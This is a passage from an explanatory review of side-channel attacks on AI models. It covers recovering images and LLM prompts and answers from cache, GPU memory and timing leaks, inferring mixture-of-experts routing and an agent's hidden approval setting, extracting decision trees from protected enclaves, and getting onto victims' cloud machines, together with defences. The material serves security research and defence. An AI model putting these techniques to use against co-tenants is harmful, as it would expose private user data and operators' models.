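The pattern of changes depends on the picture but leaves out most of the detail, because each observation shows only whether a value changed, and that value may summarise a whole patch of the picture. The attacker therefore prepares by sending their own pictures to the network and recording the patterns. They use these to train a second network to turn a pattern back into a picture, though complicated pictures come out blurred.

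The attacker then fills in the missing detail with a generative model they have trained to produce realistic pictures of the same kind. They blur each picture the model produces in the way the leak would, and adjust the picture until its blurred version matches the leaked one.

If h is the blur from the victim and x is a candidate picture, the attack looks for the x that maximises p(h|x) × p(x). The first factor measures how likely the blur is given the candidate, and uses the information from the victim. The second measures how realistic the candidate is, and depends only on the attacker's own pictures.

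Suppose a face with a cap fits the blur slightly better, scoring 0.5, than the same face without one, which scores 0.4, but only 5% of the attacker's photographs show caps. Weighting the scores by how common each kind of face is gives 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 with the cap and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 without it, so the attack removes the cap. Yuan and colleagues inspected 500 recovered faces and found some that had lost a cap or lettering. Another possible explanation for these losses is that the face-recognition network ignored the details, so they never leaked.

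The leak alone showed the shapes of handwritten digits, so recovering them didn't require the generative model. Recovered faces, X-rays and photographs of objects were usually unrecognisable without it.

Even so, the model used information from the leak rather than just inventing a plausible face or X-ray. The researchers mixed each original with 99 other pictures of the same class and checked whether the recovered picture resembled the original most. A generative model that did not use the leak would pass this test 1% of the time.

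| Pictures | What the attacker's own pictures showed | Passed, compiled network | Passed, network in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | All ten digits | 98.3% | 69.3% |
| Faces | Other people | 87.3% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays | No disease | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| Chest X-rays | Seven of the 14 diseases | 84.5% | 63.9% |

The leak therefore contains a lot of information about the individual picture, but a recovered X-ray is not a reliable medical record. When the researchers gave the compiled network X-rays they had recovered using only disease-free examples, it made the same diagnosis as for the original in 78.1% of cases. In the rest, the attacker would have a convincing X-ray that led to a different diagnosis.

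These figures come from emulated recordings, as most of HyperTheft's did. With a coarser recording tool that needed no emulation, about 26% of X-rays and half of faces passed the test. The researchers used a different type of network in those experiments, so the drop may not be entirely due to the tool.

An unprivileged co-tenant might have a better chance of recovering a picture before it reaches the neural network. Software first has to decompress the image file, and the memory accesses it makes while doing so depend on the picture. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered pictures by measuring the cache during this step. A customer can avoid this leak by decompressing the picture on their own device and sending the result.

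### Reading a conversation from table look-ups

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table with one row per token. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *I Know What You Said* that an attacker on the same computer can learn the text by watching which rows the model uses.

The spy in this attack is an ordinary app on a computer that runs its own language model, a setup some people prefer for private conversations. Many programs that run these models map the model's file into memory. If the spy maps the same file, the operating system gives both programs the same copy of the table, and the spy can use Flush+Reload to see which rows the model has just read. This often works even if a GPU runs the rest of the model, because most of these programs process the table on the CPU.

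The model's answer leaks in the right order because the model looks up each new token before producing the next. But it looks up the prompt's tokens almost simultaneously, so the spy sees which words the prompt contains but not their order, and can't tell "Anna owes Ben money" from "Ben owes Anna money".

Gao and colleagues trained two language models to clean up the results. The first filled gaps in the answer and removed stray words. It could use the timing of look-ups, because models produce tokens at a steady rate and a look-up that falls between two tokens is probably noise. The second put the prompt's words into a plausible order, using the recovered answer as context.

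The researchers measured similarity by counting the characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the recovered text into the original. On average, the recovered answers were 94.8% similar to the originals, and the prompts 82.7%. For long prompts of around 200 tokens, similarity fell to about a third because the tokens can be ordered in so many ways.

Gao and colleagues also report an average similarity in meaning of 98.7% for answers and 98.0% for prompts. The prompt figure overstates how much the prompts' own cache data reveals, because answers often repeat the question. In one test, the researchers reconstructed prompts from the recovered answers alone and scored 91.5% for meaning. Adding the prompts' cache data raised this to 96.9% and improved the wording more, raising character similarity from 55.2% to 76.2%.

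The answers came mostly from the cache, since their character similarity fell by only about ten percentage points without the clean-up model. The attack also recovered unusual phrases absent from the clean-up models' training data, such as the name "freddy krueger", so it may expose the names of real people.

The attack worked on all ten programs the researchers tested on a CPU, and on nine of them when a GPU did most of the work. The tenth kept its table on the GPU. The spy needs either permission to read the model file or an operating system that merges identical memory pages. Customers in separate virtual machines normally have neither, so the danger is greatest on personal computers and on servers where several users share an operating system.

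A program can avoid sharing the table by loading its own copy of the model. In the researchers' tests, this made loading about 17% slower and used nearly 32% more memory when several copies ran at once. They prefer to restrict which programs can share the model file's memory.

### Shared prompts in language-model services

Customers of an online language model can sometimes learn about one another's prompts by timing its replies, without measuring the hardware. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the service can reuse the work stored in its key-value cache and produce the first token sooner. When customers share the cache, one can send a guessed opening, and a fast first token shows that someone else recently sent the same text.

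Suppose a service reads 5,000 tokens per second and an attacker submits a draft contract of 2,000 tokens. The first token of the reply should take at least 0.4 seconds. If it arrives almost immediately, another customer has probably submitted the same draft. The attacker learns that someone is working on this contract, but not who. They would have to guess any text they don't already have piece by piece. A match on a very common opening, such as an app's standard instructions, reveals almost nothing.

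This is a software counterpart of Flush+Reload. Dividing the hardware between customers doesn't prevent it, because the sharing happens in the service's own software. The operator does have an advantage, because the attacker has to send requests that the service can see. Gao and colleagues note this difference from their own attack, in which the spy sends none.

Giving each customer a separate cache removes this signal between customers, but the service then has to process common text again for each of them. Selective sharing, which researchers proposed in 2025, is a compromise. The service shares its stored work on text it considers harmless, such as standard instructions, and keeps private text separate. If it sorts text incorrectly, for example by mistaking a confidential contract for a public template, that text is exposed to the same leak.

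### Reading what a GPU failed to erase

A program's data can stay in a GPU's memory after the program finishes, and the next program may be able to read it. Some attackers have used this to read other people's data directly. This is a failure to clear memory, not a side channel, and it is easier to fix than contention because a vendor can make the GPU erase leftover data.

Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, recovered pictures that Google Chrome, Adobe Reader and other programs had left in a GPU's main memory. Fragments of Chrome's window showed web addresses, account names and email titles. The researchers warned that cloud customers could also be at risk, because a GPU stays powered when a virtual machine shuts down, and the next customer to receive it could read what the last one had left. The method also worked when they tested it on virtualised platforms.

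AI models also leave data in smaller memories, such as local memory, a workspace inside a GPU's compute units. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a leak from this memory. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a spy could collect about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a kernel, adding up to 181 megabytes for each query to a language model with 7 billion parameters.

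About 80 of those megabytes were weights, far too little to copy the model but enough to recognise a public one and download it. The spy then looked for the list of numbers entering the model's last layer. This list is only about 4 kilobytes, so it fits in local memory. The spy could multiply it by the downloaded weights to calculate the next token of the victim's answer. The recovered conversation was easy to follow, with a few repeated, missing or wrong words. Trail of Bits had made the attack simpler by replacing one of the victim program's multiplication routines with a more typical one.

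In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) showed that GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm can leak data left over in registers, which hold the numbers a GPU is currently working on. On a Qualcomm phone GPU, they captured up to 44.4% of one output of an image network's first layer from a single run. That layer filters the picture without rearranging it, so parts of the picture were clearly visible in the captured data.

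Pustelnik and colleagues recovered text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on an NVIDIA RTX 2070. GPT-2 represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are about 51 million possible lists, so the attacker can calculate them in advance and compare them with the leftover data. The researchers found no wrong or missing tokens, but each took 22.5 seconds to identify. The attacker had to know which model the victim was using.

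The table shows vendors' differing responses as of January 2024, when both reports appeared. AMD's entry is more recent because the company updated its advice until July 2025.

| Vendor | Leftover local memory | Leftover registers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips and apparently on some older devices; the M2 MacBook Air still leaked | Said it was working on a fix |
| Qualcomm | Firmware fix for some devices | Said it was working on a fix |
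| Imagination | Driver fix in December 2023 | Not tested |
| NVIDIA | Said its GPUs were not affected | Said it was working on a fix |
| Arm | Said its GPUs were not affected | Not tested |
| AMD | Optional protected mode, from May 2024 | The same mode |

CERT/CC, which coordinates the reporting of security flaws, likewise records that Trail of Bits saw no local-memory leak on NVIDIA devices. This finding matters to cloud customers because many AI services run on NVIDIA's GPUs, but it doesn't cover the leak from registers.

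AMD's fix is a new GPU mode that is off by default, so it protects customers only if their operator has turned it on. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the mode stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. In *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, AMD offers the same mode for the leak described in *Whispering Pixels*. AMD expects the mode to reduce performance most where many programs would otherwise run together, so an operator who shares AMD GPUs to save money has a financial reason to leave it off.

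## Can side channels reveal what a model decides?

An attacker who can't reconstruct a patient's X-ray may still learn the diagnosis, because the diagnosis contains much less information than the image. Identifying one of 16 possible diagnoses takes only four bits, which even a poor side channel can leak.

A side channel can reveal a model's decision if the decision changes the amount or order of the hardware's work. A decision tree takes different branches for different inputs. Some neural networks stop at an early layer when their confidence score is high enough, and others pass each input to only a few of their many sub-networks. An ordinary neural network does nearly the same work for every input, so its decisions should be harder to detect. Song and colleagues could detect refusals only where the refusals were much shorter than normal answers.

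### From cache misses to labels

Even ordinary networks leave some trace of an input's class. In *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?*, Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2018) ran two image classifiers on an Intel processor and counted cache misses for four classes of handwritten digits from MNIST and four classes of small photographs from CIFAR-10. In both datasets, the average count differed between every pair of these classes by more than chance would explain. They suggest the counts differ because different classes activate different neurons, but they did not test this.

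Finding a statistical difference is much weaker than demonstrating a working attack. Suppose pictures of cats cause 1,000 cache misses on average and pictures of dogs cause 1,010, but the count for a single picture typically varies by 50. With 1,000 pictures of each animal, the difference in averages is almost certainly real. But a spy who sees one count and guesses "dog" whenever it is above 1,005 would be right only about 54% of the time. Alam and Mukhopadhyay did not try to classify single pictures, and they read the counters with administrator rights.

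Wang (2022), in *Applied Machine Learning for Analyzing and Defending against Side Channel Threats*, built a working attack on six neural networks that sorted photographs into five kinds of flower. The attacker was an ordinary user on the same machine who used Flush+Reload to count calls to a few functions in the AI software. The attacker knew the networks' weights and had practised on copies.

MobileNet v1 leaked the most of the six networks. The spy could tell daisies from other flowers with 99% accuracy and name the right flower 75.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For the other five networks, the spy named the right flower between 31.4% and 51.5% of the time. Their daisy scores, at most 78.5%, are harder to interpret, because a spy who always answered "not a daisy" would be right 80% of the time if the five flowers were equally common. It is unclear why MobileNet v1 leaked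 so much more, since its standard version runs the same layers for every picture.

### Timing a matrix unit that powers down

Decisions are easier to detect in networks that do less work for some inputs. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) used AMX, the matrix unit in Intel's server processors, which Dizani and colleagues used to find zero weights. To save power, the processor switches this unit off in stages when no program is using it. One multiplication takes about 50 processor cycles when the unit is fully on, and up to 20,000 when it has to power up from the deepest stage.

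The spy and the victim take turns on the same processor core. In each turn, the spy times a multiplication, which is fast if the victim has recently used the hardware unit that performs it and slow otherwise. The spy needs no special rights, shared memory or performance counters, but it does need to send inputs to the model.

The researchers tested small models that they had built themselves. A random guess would be right half the time in each test.

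| What the spy tried to learn | Victim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two sub-networks ran | 24 layers against 16 or fewer | 100% |
| The same | 24 layers against 19 | 90% |
| The same | 24 layers against 21 | 69% |
| The same | 24 layers against 22 | 46% |
| Whether the network stopped early | Six-layer image network | 99.72% |
| Whether an input was in the training data | 24-layer text network | 81% |

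The first four rows concern a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each input to one or more sub-networks called experts. The attack worked because one expert was much deeper than the other, and it failed when their depths were nearly equal. The researchers compare their design to the language model Mixtral, but Mixtral's experts are all the same size, so the 100% figure is little evidence of how well the attack would work on models of that kind.

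The early-exit result is more worrying because it defeats a common defence. A programmer can hide an early exit by adding dummy instructions until both paths take the same time. But if those instructions don't use the matrix unit, the unit still powers down, and the spy can detect the exit because the spy's next multiplication is slow.

An early exit can also reveal whether a record was in the training data, because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on and so stop sooner. The attacker must already have the record, such as a patient's scan. The attack recognised 78% of training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of other inputs. If an attacker tested 1,000 records, ten of which were in the training data, the attack would find about eight of the ten but also flag about 158 others.

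A later summary by Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, also titled *GATEBLEED*, labels the text network as having a billion parameters, but the dimensions in the full paper imply about ten million, excluding the vocabulary table. Small networks trained on little data often memorise that data, which makes training examples easier to recognise.

Intel confirmed the leak. In June 2024 the server maker Lenovo released firmware that removes the deepest power stages, but according to the summary, an attacker on the same machine can still infer training data. Keeping the unit on all the time stops both this leak and the one that Dizani and colleagues found, but uses more power. An operating system could instead reset the unit whenever it switches between programs. This has an overhead of less than 2% in power and speed at fewer than ten switches per second, but slows programs by about 30% at 1,000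 switches per second. An operator who never lets two customers share a core doesn't need either measure against this local attack.

### Which experts run

The choice of experts in a large mixture-of-experts model can reveal what the model is processing, even though its many experts are the same size. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 26 mixture-of-experts layers, each of which uses six of its 64 experts for each token. Six experts can be chosen from 64 in about 75 million ways, so the choices across all 26 layers can be very distinctive.

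Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *MoEcho* that a prompt leaks less than an answer, as in Gao and colleagues' attack. Each expert processes all the prompt tokens assigned to it together, so a spy can learn at most how many tokens each expert received. Six experts handle each token, so a 100-token prompt produces 600 assignments, or about nine per expert. The topic affects which experts are busy and which are idle. For the answer, a spy could see which six experts handled each token.

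The researchers first recorded the experts' work directly rather than through a side channel. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 received clearly different amounts of work for prompts about the common cold and about haemophilia. Only 85 did for prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer, so similar topics are harder to tell apart.

They then measured expert choices through side channels and reported success rates of 99.8% in inferring patients' private inputs from healthcare records and 92.8% in reconstructing answers. On a CPU, the spy had to share a core and the model's software library with the victim. On a GPU, the spy needed the same shared library and access to the performance counters, which NVIDIA closes to ordinary users by default. These figures show that expert choices contain a lot of private information, but an ordinary co-tenant would usually find them much harder to observe.

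Running every expert for every token would hide which experts the model chose. But Kalyanapu and colleagues calculate that this could make a model that normally uses two of its 16 experts up to eight times slower.

### An agent's approval setting

Expert choices can also reveal an instruction the operator gave the model beforehand. Fu and colleagues studied agents, which are language models that use tools, for example to delete files or send messages. An operator can instruct an agent to ask the user before taking a consequential action, or to act without asking. The researchers tested whether a neighbour on the same GPU could learn which instruction was active. This is a question of confidentiality, since an agent may follow its instruction perfectly and still reveal it.

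The spy began measuring after the model had processed the setting. Both versions of the setting had the same number of tokens and were followed by the same task. But the model uses its stored results for the setting when it processes the task, so the setting affects the router's input and therefore which experts it selects. The software ran each selected expert separately, so using more experts took longer. In all 24 tasks of one experiment, the version that used more distinct experts also took longer to run.

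The spy used Kim and colleagues' method to time the victim's turns on an NVIDIA A100. The main study covered 120 scenarios, including deleting data, disclosing information and changing permissions. For unapproved actions, the spy identified the setting with 94.17% balanced accuracy.

The agent often took the same action under both settings. For instance, it might ask for approval under either one when the user had withdrawn permission. On 170 tasks where the action was the same, and so could not reveal the setting, the spy still scored 88.82%. It scored only slightly higher, 91.98%, when the actions differed. The timing therefore reflects how the model processes the instruction, not just what it decides.

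These results depend on assumptions that favour the spy. The spy had rehearsed the exact task under both settings on the same GPU, the victim handled one request at a time, and no third customer was using that part of the GPU. The spy also had to share the whole GPU or the same MIG instance with the victim, since a timing program in a neighbouring instance detected nothing.

The attack is also easy to notice because it raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. When the spy measured less often, the response time rose to only 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%.

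The researchers tested padding, which keeps activity constant whichever experts the model needs, on a programmable circuit board rather than the GPU. They used the board to replay expert activity recorded from another model and measured the board's power use. Averaging over five requests, they identified the setting 87.5% of the time without padding and 52.8% with it. Padding also more than doubled the time that the circuits were active.

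Taking the setting out of the model worked better. The agent always proposed the action and a separate program then applied the rule, so the GPU did the same work under both settings. The attack's accuracy fell from 95.83% to 37.50%, counting cases where it gave no answer as errors. It gave no answer in ten of 48 cases and was right in 18 of the other 38, about what guessing would achieve. The final decisions were still correct in all 48 cases.

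The test was easy for the separate program because the researchers told it what kind of action each task involved and whether the user had authorised it. An agent with many tools would need a reliable way to determine both. The researchers also did not test whether the separate program leaks the setting through the CPU.

Software that combines the experts' work into a fixed series of GPU kernels might leak less. Fu and colleagues examined vLLM, which does this, and found the same sequence of 216 kernels in all 360 steps they recorded. But they recorded the model while it was writing answers, whereas the attack measures it while it is reading the task. Identical kernels can also still take different amounts of time.

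### When the decision path is the model

An attacker who learns enough of a decision tree's decisions can reconstruct the whole model. A tree for loan applications might first check whether income is above 30,000, then check age or existing debt depending on the result, and continue until it reaches an answer. Banks and hospitals use decision trees, and some owners run them in trusted execution environments to hide them from the cloud operator.

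In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) act as that operator. They control the host's operating system or the software that runs its virtual machines, and can send inputs to the model. On AMD's SEV, they run the protected machine one instruction at a time and read counters that show which way each branch went. On Intel's SGX, they recover the processor's record of recent branches, which remains after the protected program stops.

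An attacker who can see the path through the tree changes one input value at a time. If raising or lowering the income changes the path at the first check, that check must test income. The attacker then finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. For incomes between 0 and 100,000, ten queries narrow it to within about 100. A tree with many possible inputs takes longer, because the attacker may have to try each of them at every check.

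The researchers tested this search on ten trees trained on public data and compared it with an older attack that uses only the model's answers. The copies made with the side channel gave the same answers as the originals on all the training data. The table shows five of the trees.

| Data | Depth of tree | Queries, answers only | Answers that matched | Queries with side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
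| Iris flowers | 5 | 24 | 95% | 55 |
| Breast cancer | 7 | 597 | 81% | 305 |
| Diabetes | 17 | 193 | 54% | 6,508 |
| Appliances | 17 | 28,088 | 100% | 4,090 |
| CT scans | 32 | 145 | 3% | 20,632 |

The older attack did so badly on the CT scans because it ran out of time. The side channel lets the attacker finish recovering the tree, though it doesn't always reduce the number of queries.

These figures evaluate the search method but don't show how well it works on every protected machine. On Intel's hardware, the branch record holds only about 11 decisions, and six of the ten trees are deeper than that. The researchers expect that an existing technique could extend the record, but they have not tried it.

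Whether a tree leaks also depends on the compiler, which turns source code into a program, so a model's owner can't judge the risk from the source code alone. The compiler can translate a check into a branch, which the attacker can see, or into instructions that run the same way whatever the result. In OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, the optimised version leaked on AMD's hardware when built with one compiler but had no vulnerable branch when built with another.

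A more dependable defence is software that performs the same steps and memory accesses for every input, though it runs more slowly. Combining many decision trees and returning only their average or majority answer helps less. Sander and colleagues argue that the attacker could still recover each tree's checks and thresholds, and would only have to estimate the answers at the ends of its paths.

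## How exposed are services in production?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers put the spy and the victim on the same machine themselves. A real attacker has to get onto the victim's machine through the cloud's ordinary ordering system, confirm that it is the right machine, and distinguish the victim's activity from other customers'. For most attacks, the attacker must also have practised on a similar model. Researchers have managed several of these steps in commercial clouds, but mostly on ordinary processors and against programs that weren't AI models.

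### Who has a neighbour?

A co-tenant attack requires an attacker to run a program on the same machine. Users of a hosted chatbot can't do that. If the chatbot's owner rents whole servers, other cloud customers can't either, and an outsider can only time the replies, as in the attack on shared prompts. A company that rents one GPU in a larger server is more exposed, because it shares main memory with whoever rents the other GPUs.

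Some cloud providers rent out parts of a GPU, including Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr, according to Jin and colleagues. One Azure product gives each customer a third of an NVIDIA A10, with 8 gigabytes of memory. Customers often use these shares for virtual desktops and games, but 8 gigabytes could also hold a language model with 3 billion 16-bit weights, which take up 6 gigabytes.

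Programs that share a GPU may belong to the same customer. *SGDRC* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud providers often put urgent and low-priority inference services on the same GPU to keep it busy, but doesn't specify whether those services belong to different customers. The time slicing that AWS recommends lets one customer run several of its own programs on a GPU. A leak between those programs matters mainly if the customer resells the service to clients or runs software it doesn't trust.

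Smaller models often run on serverless platforms, where customers upload a program and the provider decides which machines run it. Yang and colleagues (2026) note that AWS, Microsoft and Alibaba all report model serving as a common use of their serverless platforms. These platforms put many customers on each machine, and researchers have measured co-location most thoroughly there.

On cars, cameras and personal computers, the attacker doesn't need to search for the right machine. The spying code can arrive in an app or in another supplier's software, and there are usually fewer other programs sharing the hardware and adding noise to its measurements.

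### Getting onto the victim's machine

In *Everywhere All at Once*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried to get an attacker's program onto the same machines as victims' programs on Google Cloud Run, a serverless platform. They used one account as the attacker and two as victims, in three American data centres. Cloud Run usually starts each account's programs on a preferred group of machines, so launching many copies doesn't guarantee sharing a machine with a victim. The researchers launched 4,800 copies of the attacker's program, and in four of the six combinations of victim and data centre, none shared a machine with a copy of the victim's program.

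The attack worked much better once it exploited the way Cloud Run spreads a program over extra machines when demand for it stays high. By creating that demand, the attacker reached at least one copy of the victim's program every time. The table shows the average share of the victim's copies that the attacker reached when the victim ran 100.

| Data centre | Machines found | First victim | Second victim | Cost of one attack |
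|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | 474 | 97.7% | 99.7% | $24 |
| us-central1 | 1,702 | 61.3% | 90.0% | $23 |
| us-west1 | 199 | 100% | 100% | $27 |

An attacker who wants to study a model needs to reach only one copy, because every copy normally has the same architecture and weights. Spying on a particular user is harder because the attacker must be on the machine that processes that user's data. If the service spreads its work evenly, an attacker who reaches 61% of the copies has at best a 61% chance of learning the diagnosis from one patient's scan.

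The prices also leave out the time needed to prepare an account. Zhao and colleagues say providers often limit new accounts, for example to ten copies of a program, and raise the limit only after months of steady use.

Microsoft's platform had a weakness similar to Google's. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) attacked their own victim account on Azure Functions five times and reached its machines every time. Their 64 attack programs spread over 230 machines on average. The experiments, including preparation, cost less than $25 in total. They covered only one victim program in one region.

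A customer can avoid sharing hardware with other customers by renting a dedicated machine, but this costs much more. For a service that handles 30 million short requests a year, Shao and colleagues estimated a monthly cost of about $17 on AWS's serverless platform and at least $323 on a dedicated AWS machine. On Azure, the figures were $33 and $444.

A provider could instead change how it assigns programs to machines. Random assignment doesn't help, because an attacker who launches enough programs will eventually have one on almost every machine. Shao and colleagues propose putting a customer's new programs on machines the customer already uses or, if those are full, on the machine with the fewest other customers. In a simulation, this cut the attackers' success rate from 49.5% to 5.6% with five attacking accounts, and from 100% to 30.6% with 50. An attacker with many accounts would therefore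 still often succeed.

The papers on GPU attacks report no comparable measurements. Jin and colleagues assumed the attacker already shared the victim's GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues relied on earlier studies of co-location, and Zhang and colleagues created both their virtual machines inside one they had rented. Co-location is probably more expensive in a GPU cloud, because GPU time costs more and an attacker can't cheaply run hundreds of programs across the data centre.

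### Recognising the machine

Cloud Run hides the identity of its machines, but Zhao and colleagues found that a program could still estimate when its machine had last started. Processors contain a counter that begins at zero when the machine starts and rises at a steady rate. If it rises 2 billion times a second and has reached 1,728 trillion, the machine has been running for 864,000 seconds, or ten days. Two programs that calculate the same starting time are probably on the same machine.

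This method is useful for mapping a data centre, but it needs a measurement from each program, and a real victim wouldn't cooperate. Shao and colleagues could confirm co-location on Azure because their victim ran the same measuring program as the attacker. Zhao and colleagues checked their results with a covert channel, which also requires both sides to take part. An attacker could instead send requests to the victim's service and see whether the shared hardware becomes busy at the same moments, but this works only if outsiders can trigger the service, and the requests may appear in the victim's logs.

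A customer can also recognise a particular GPU. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) describes a test on 24 NVIDIA H200s rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. Each measurement took about 2.9 seconds. Measurements from the same GPU were usually closer to one another than to those from other GPUs, but occasionally varied a lot. An attacker could use this to tell whether the cloud had assigned them the same GPU again, but not to find out who was using the server's other GPUs.

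Zhao and colleagues reported their findings to Google in August 2023. Google treated them as an abuse risk and gave the case to its Trust & Safety team. The researchers had suggested hiding the counter's true value and speed, which recent processors can do for virtual machines without slowing them down. Hiding them would make it harder for an attacker to recognise a machine, but not to get a program placed on it. Shao and colleagues could still use the counter on Azure in their later study.

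### Practising on the right model

Companies often reveal some of the information an attacker needs to practise an attack. Shao and colleagues point out that Airbnb has disclosed which open-source projects it uses and that Netflix has published one of its internal tools.

An attacker may be able to learn more by asking the model questions. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that identifies the serving software and type of hardware from prompts and replies alone. The method works because different systems round numbers slightly differently. For example, the same model computes slightly different scores for the possible next tokens on an A100 and an H100, which can change the reply. An attacker could use the results to choose a matching GPU to practise on, but would still need a copy of the model or a close substitute.

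### Finding the signal among other customers

In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested whether Prime+Probe attacks on the last-level cache are practical on Cloud Run, with other customers' programs running as usual. Cloud companies have long doubted that cache attacks would work on a busy machine, and Zhao and colleagues report that a security paper from AWS ruled out this kind as impractical.

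Existing methods for preparing a Prime+Probe attack took 10 to 24 times as long on Cloud Run as on a quiet machine. With these methods, preparing to monitor the whole cache would have taken at least 14.6 hours, but serverless programs typically stay on a machine for only minutes or tens of minutes. The researchers developed a method that reduced the preparation time to 2.4 minutes.

They then attacked a program that created digital signatures with old code known to leak. Each signature depends on a secret random number, and an attacker who learns enough of its bits can work out the signing key. They found a signal in 47 of 52 spy-victim pairs. In those 47, they recovered 68% of the secret bits on average, with a median of 81%, and about 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. Once the spy had reached the victim's machine, the attack took 19 seconds on average.

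This disproves the general claim that noise makes cache attacks impractical in a public cloud. It doesn't show how well the method would recover a model's architecture, because the signature code repeated a short step for each secret bit and the researchers knew exactly which part of the program to watch. Despite the result, cloud companies still doubted that attackers could co-locate with a target and overcome the noise, according to *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, a later summary of the work by Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025).

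Cloud providers have already blocked several of the methods that worked best in the laboratory. They no longer let customers share identical memory pages, so Flush+Reload, which Yan et al. and Gao et al. relied on, doesn't work between customers.

Providers also generally stop two customers from using the same processor core at the same time. *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)* (Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues) reports that AWS's main rental service, EC2, gives customers separate first- and second-level caches. AWS also allows access to hardware performance counters only on dedicated machines, but customers of Fargate, its serverless container service, can't choose a dedicated machine. A spy on a shared machine can still use Prime+Probe on the last-level cache or measure contention.

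Some attacks on AI models also need more time or less interference than an attacker has in a shared cloud. Dizani and colleagues took 50 minutes to search for zero weights, longer than many serverless programs stay on one machine. Kim and colleagues' attack was much less accurate when other programs ran on the GPU, and Song and colleagues' attack failed against a production set-up of vLLM.

### Would anyone notice a real attack?

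These studies can't show how often criminals or rival companies use side channels, because the researchers attacked their own accounts and machines. A lack of public reports wouldn't show that such attacks are rare, because the attacking program reads only its own memory and times its own work, which leaves no record of forbidden access. To the provider, it may look like any other demanding program.

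The victim has even less information. Daneshmand and colleagues note that cloud customers usually can't see the counters and system processes that most detection methods need. Some attacks have visible effects. The one by Fu and colleagues tripled the victim's median response time, but slow replies have many ordinary causes. If a competitor later offers a similar model, the victim can't easily tell whether the competitor used a side channel.

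A lack of reports is better evidence against widespread attacks than against a few careful attacks on valuable targets. If victims had an independent 1% chance of discovering and reporting each attack, 20 attacks would produce no reports about 82% of the time, whereas 1,000 attacks would almost certainly produce at least one.

### Easier ways to steal a model

An attacker who wants the weights would do better to steal a password to the company's storage or bribe an employee who has access. The 70-billion-weight model discussed earlier occupies 140 gigabytes. Downloading an exact copy over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes about 19 minutes, while the NVLink covert channel would need months.

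Attackers can also break into the machines that run the model. Jain and colleagues point out that inference services keep the same weights in memory for long periods, often on rented hardware in many places. They cite the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, to show how one compromised piece of software can give attackers access to otherwise isolated machines. The direct attacks that worry them include Hermes, which reconstructed a network exactly from its PCIe traffic but requires physical access to the server, and TunnelS, which used a modified driver to copy a GPU's memory without interrupting the model.

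An attacker without access to the machines can train a substitute on the model's answers. The copy is imperfect and may require many queries, which the provider can count and limit. But the attacker needs only an account and doesn't have to find the victim's server.

Observers on the network may also learn some of what a co-tenant could. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud LLM Services* (2026) examines attacks that try to identify the model and the type of prompt from encrypted traffic. The observer can't read the messages but can see when packets arrive. To do this, the observer needs access to the user's connection, which an internet provider or office network operator already has.

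A side channel is most useful to an attacker who has no password, no network access and no way to query the model. Such an attacker might target a hospital's internal diagnostic model, but couldn't use queries to check whether their spy program was running on the same machine as the model.

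## Do GPU partitions and confidential computing stop the leaks?

Dividing a GPU into separate instances stops attacks in which one tenant spies on another by displacing data in the GPU's cache, but researchers have found several other signals that leak between instances. Confidential computing stops the machine's operator from reading a customer's memory but leaves many side channels open, as the companies that sell it acknowledge.

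### What MIG separates

Each MIG instance has its own compute units, L2 cache slices, memory controllers, memory channels and ports on the crossbar, the network that carries data between compute units and memory. NVIDIA tells customers that programs in different instances run "separate and isolated", and that a failure in one does not affect the others. In *MIG-Backed vGPU*, NVIDIA also promises hardware-level isolation when each virtual machine has its own instance.

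This should defeat Prime+Probe on the L2 cache, which works only if the victim's data can evict the spy's. Gu and colleagues tested this by filling every cache set in one instance and running many kinds of GPU activity in another. Reads, writes and kernel launches in the second instance never evicted data from the first. The only exception was a program closing its connection to the GPU, which emptied the L2 cache of every instance. Most programs do this only when they finish, so a spy would learn little from it.

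### Kernel launches cross the partition

The leak Gu and colleagues did find comes from memory barriers. Suppose one part of a program writes a result to memory and then sets a flag to show that it is ready. Processors often reorder memory operations to save time, so the flag might become visible to another part of the program before the result does. A barrier prevents this by making later operations wait for earlier ones to finish.

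On an H100, launching a kernel triggers barriers that reach the L2 cache slices of every instance. The researchers first saw this in NVIDIA's profiler, which reads performance counters. They profiled a program that only counted upwards and normally made about 2,000 L2 cache requests. When a program in another instance launched kernels continuously, the profiler showed about 43,000 requests, nearly all of them barriers.

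An ordinary customer usually can't run the profiler, so the researchers looked for an effect on timing. A neighbour's kernel launches slowed loads from memory by less than 1%. Random variation often hid this difference for ordinary loads, but one special type of load gave much steadier timings. With it, a spy with no extra privileges could tell when a neighbour was launching kernels.

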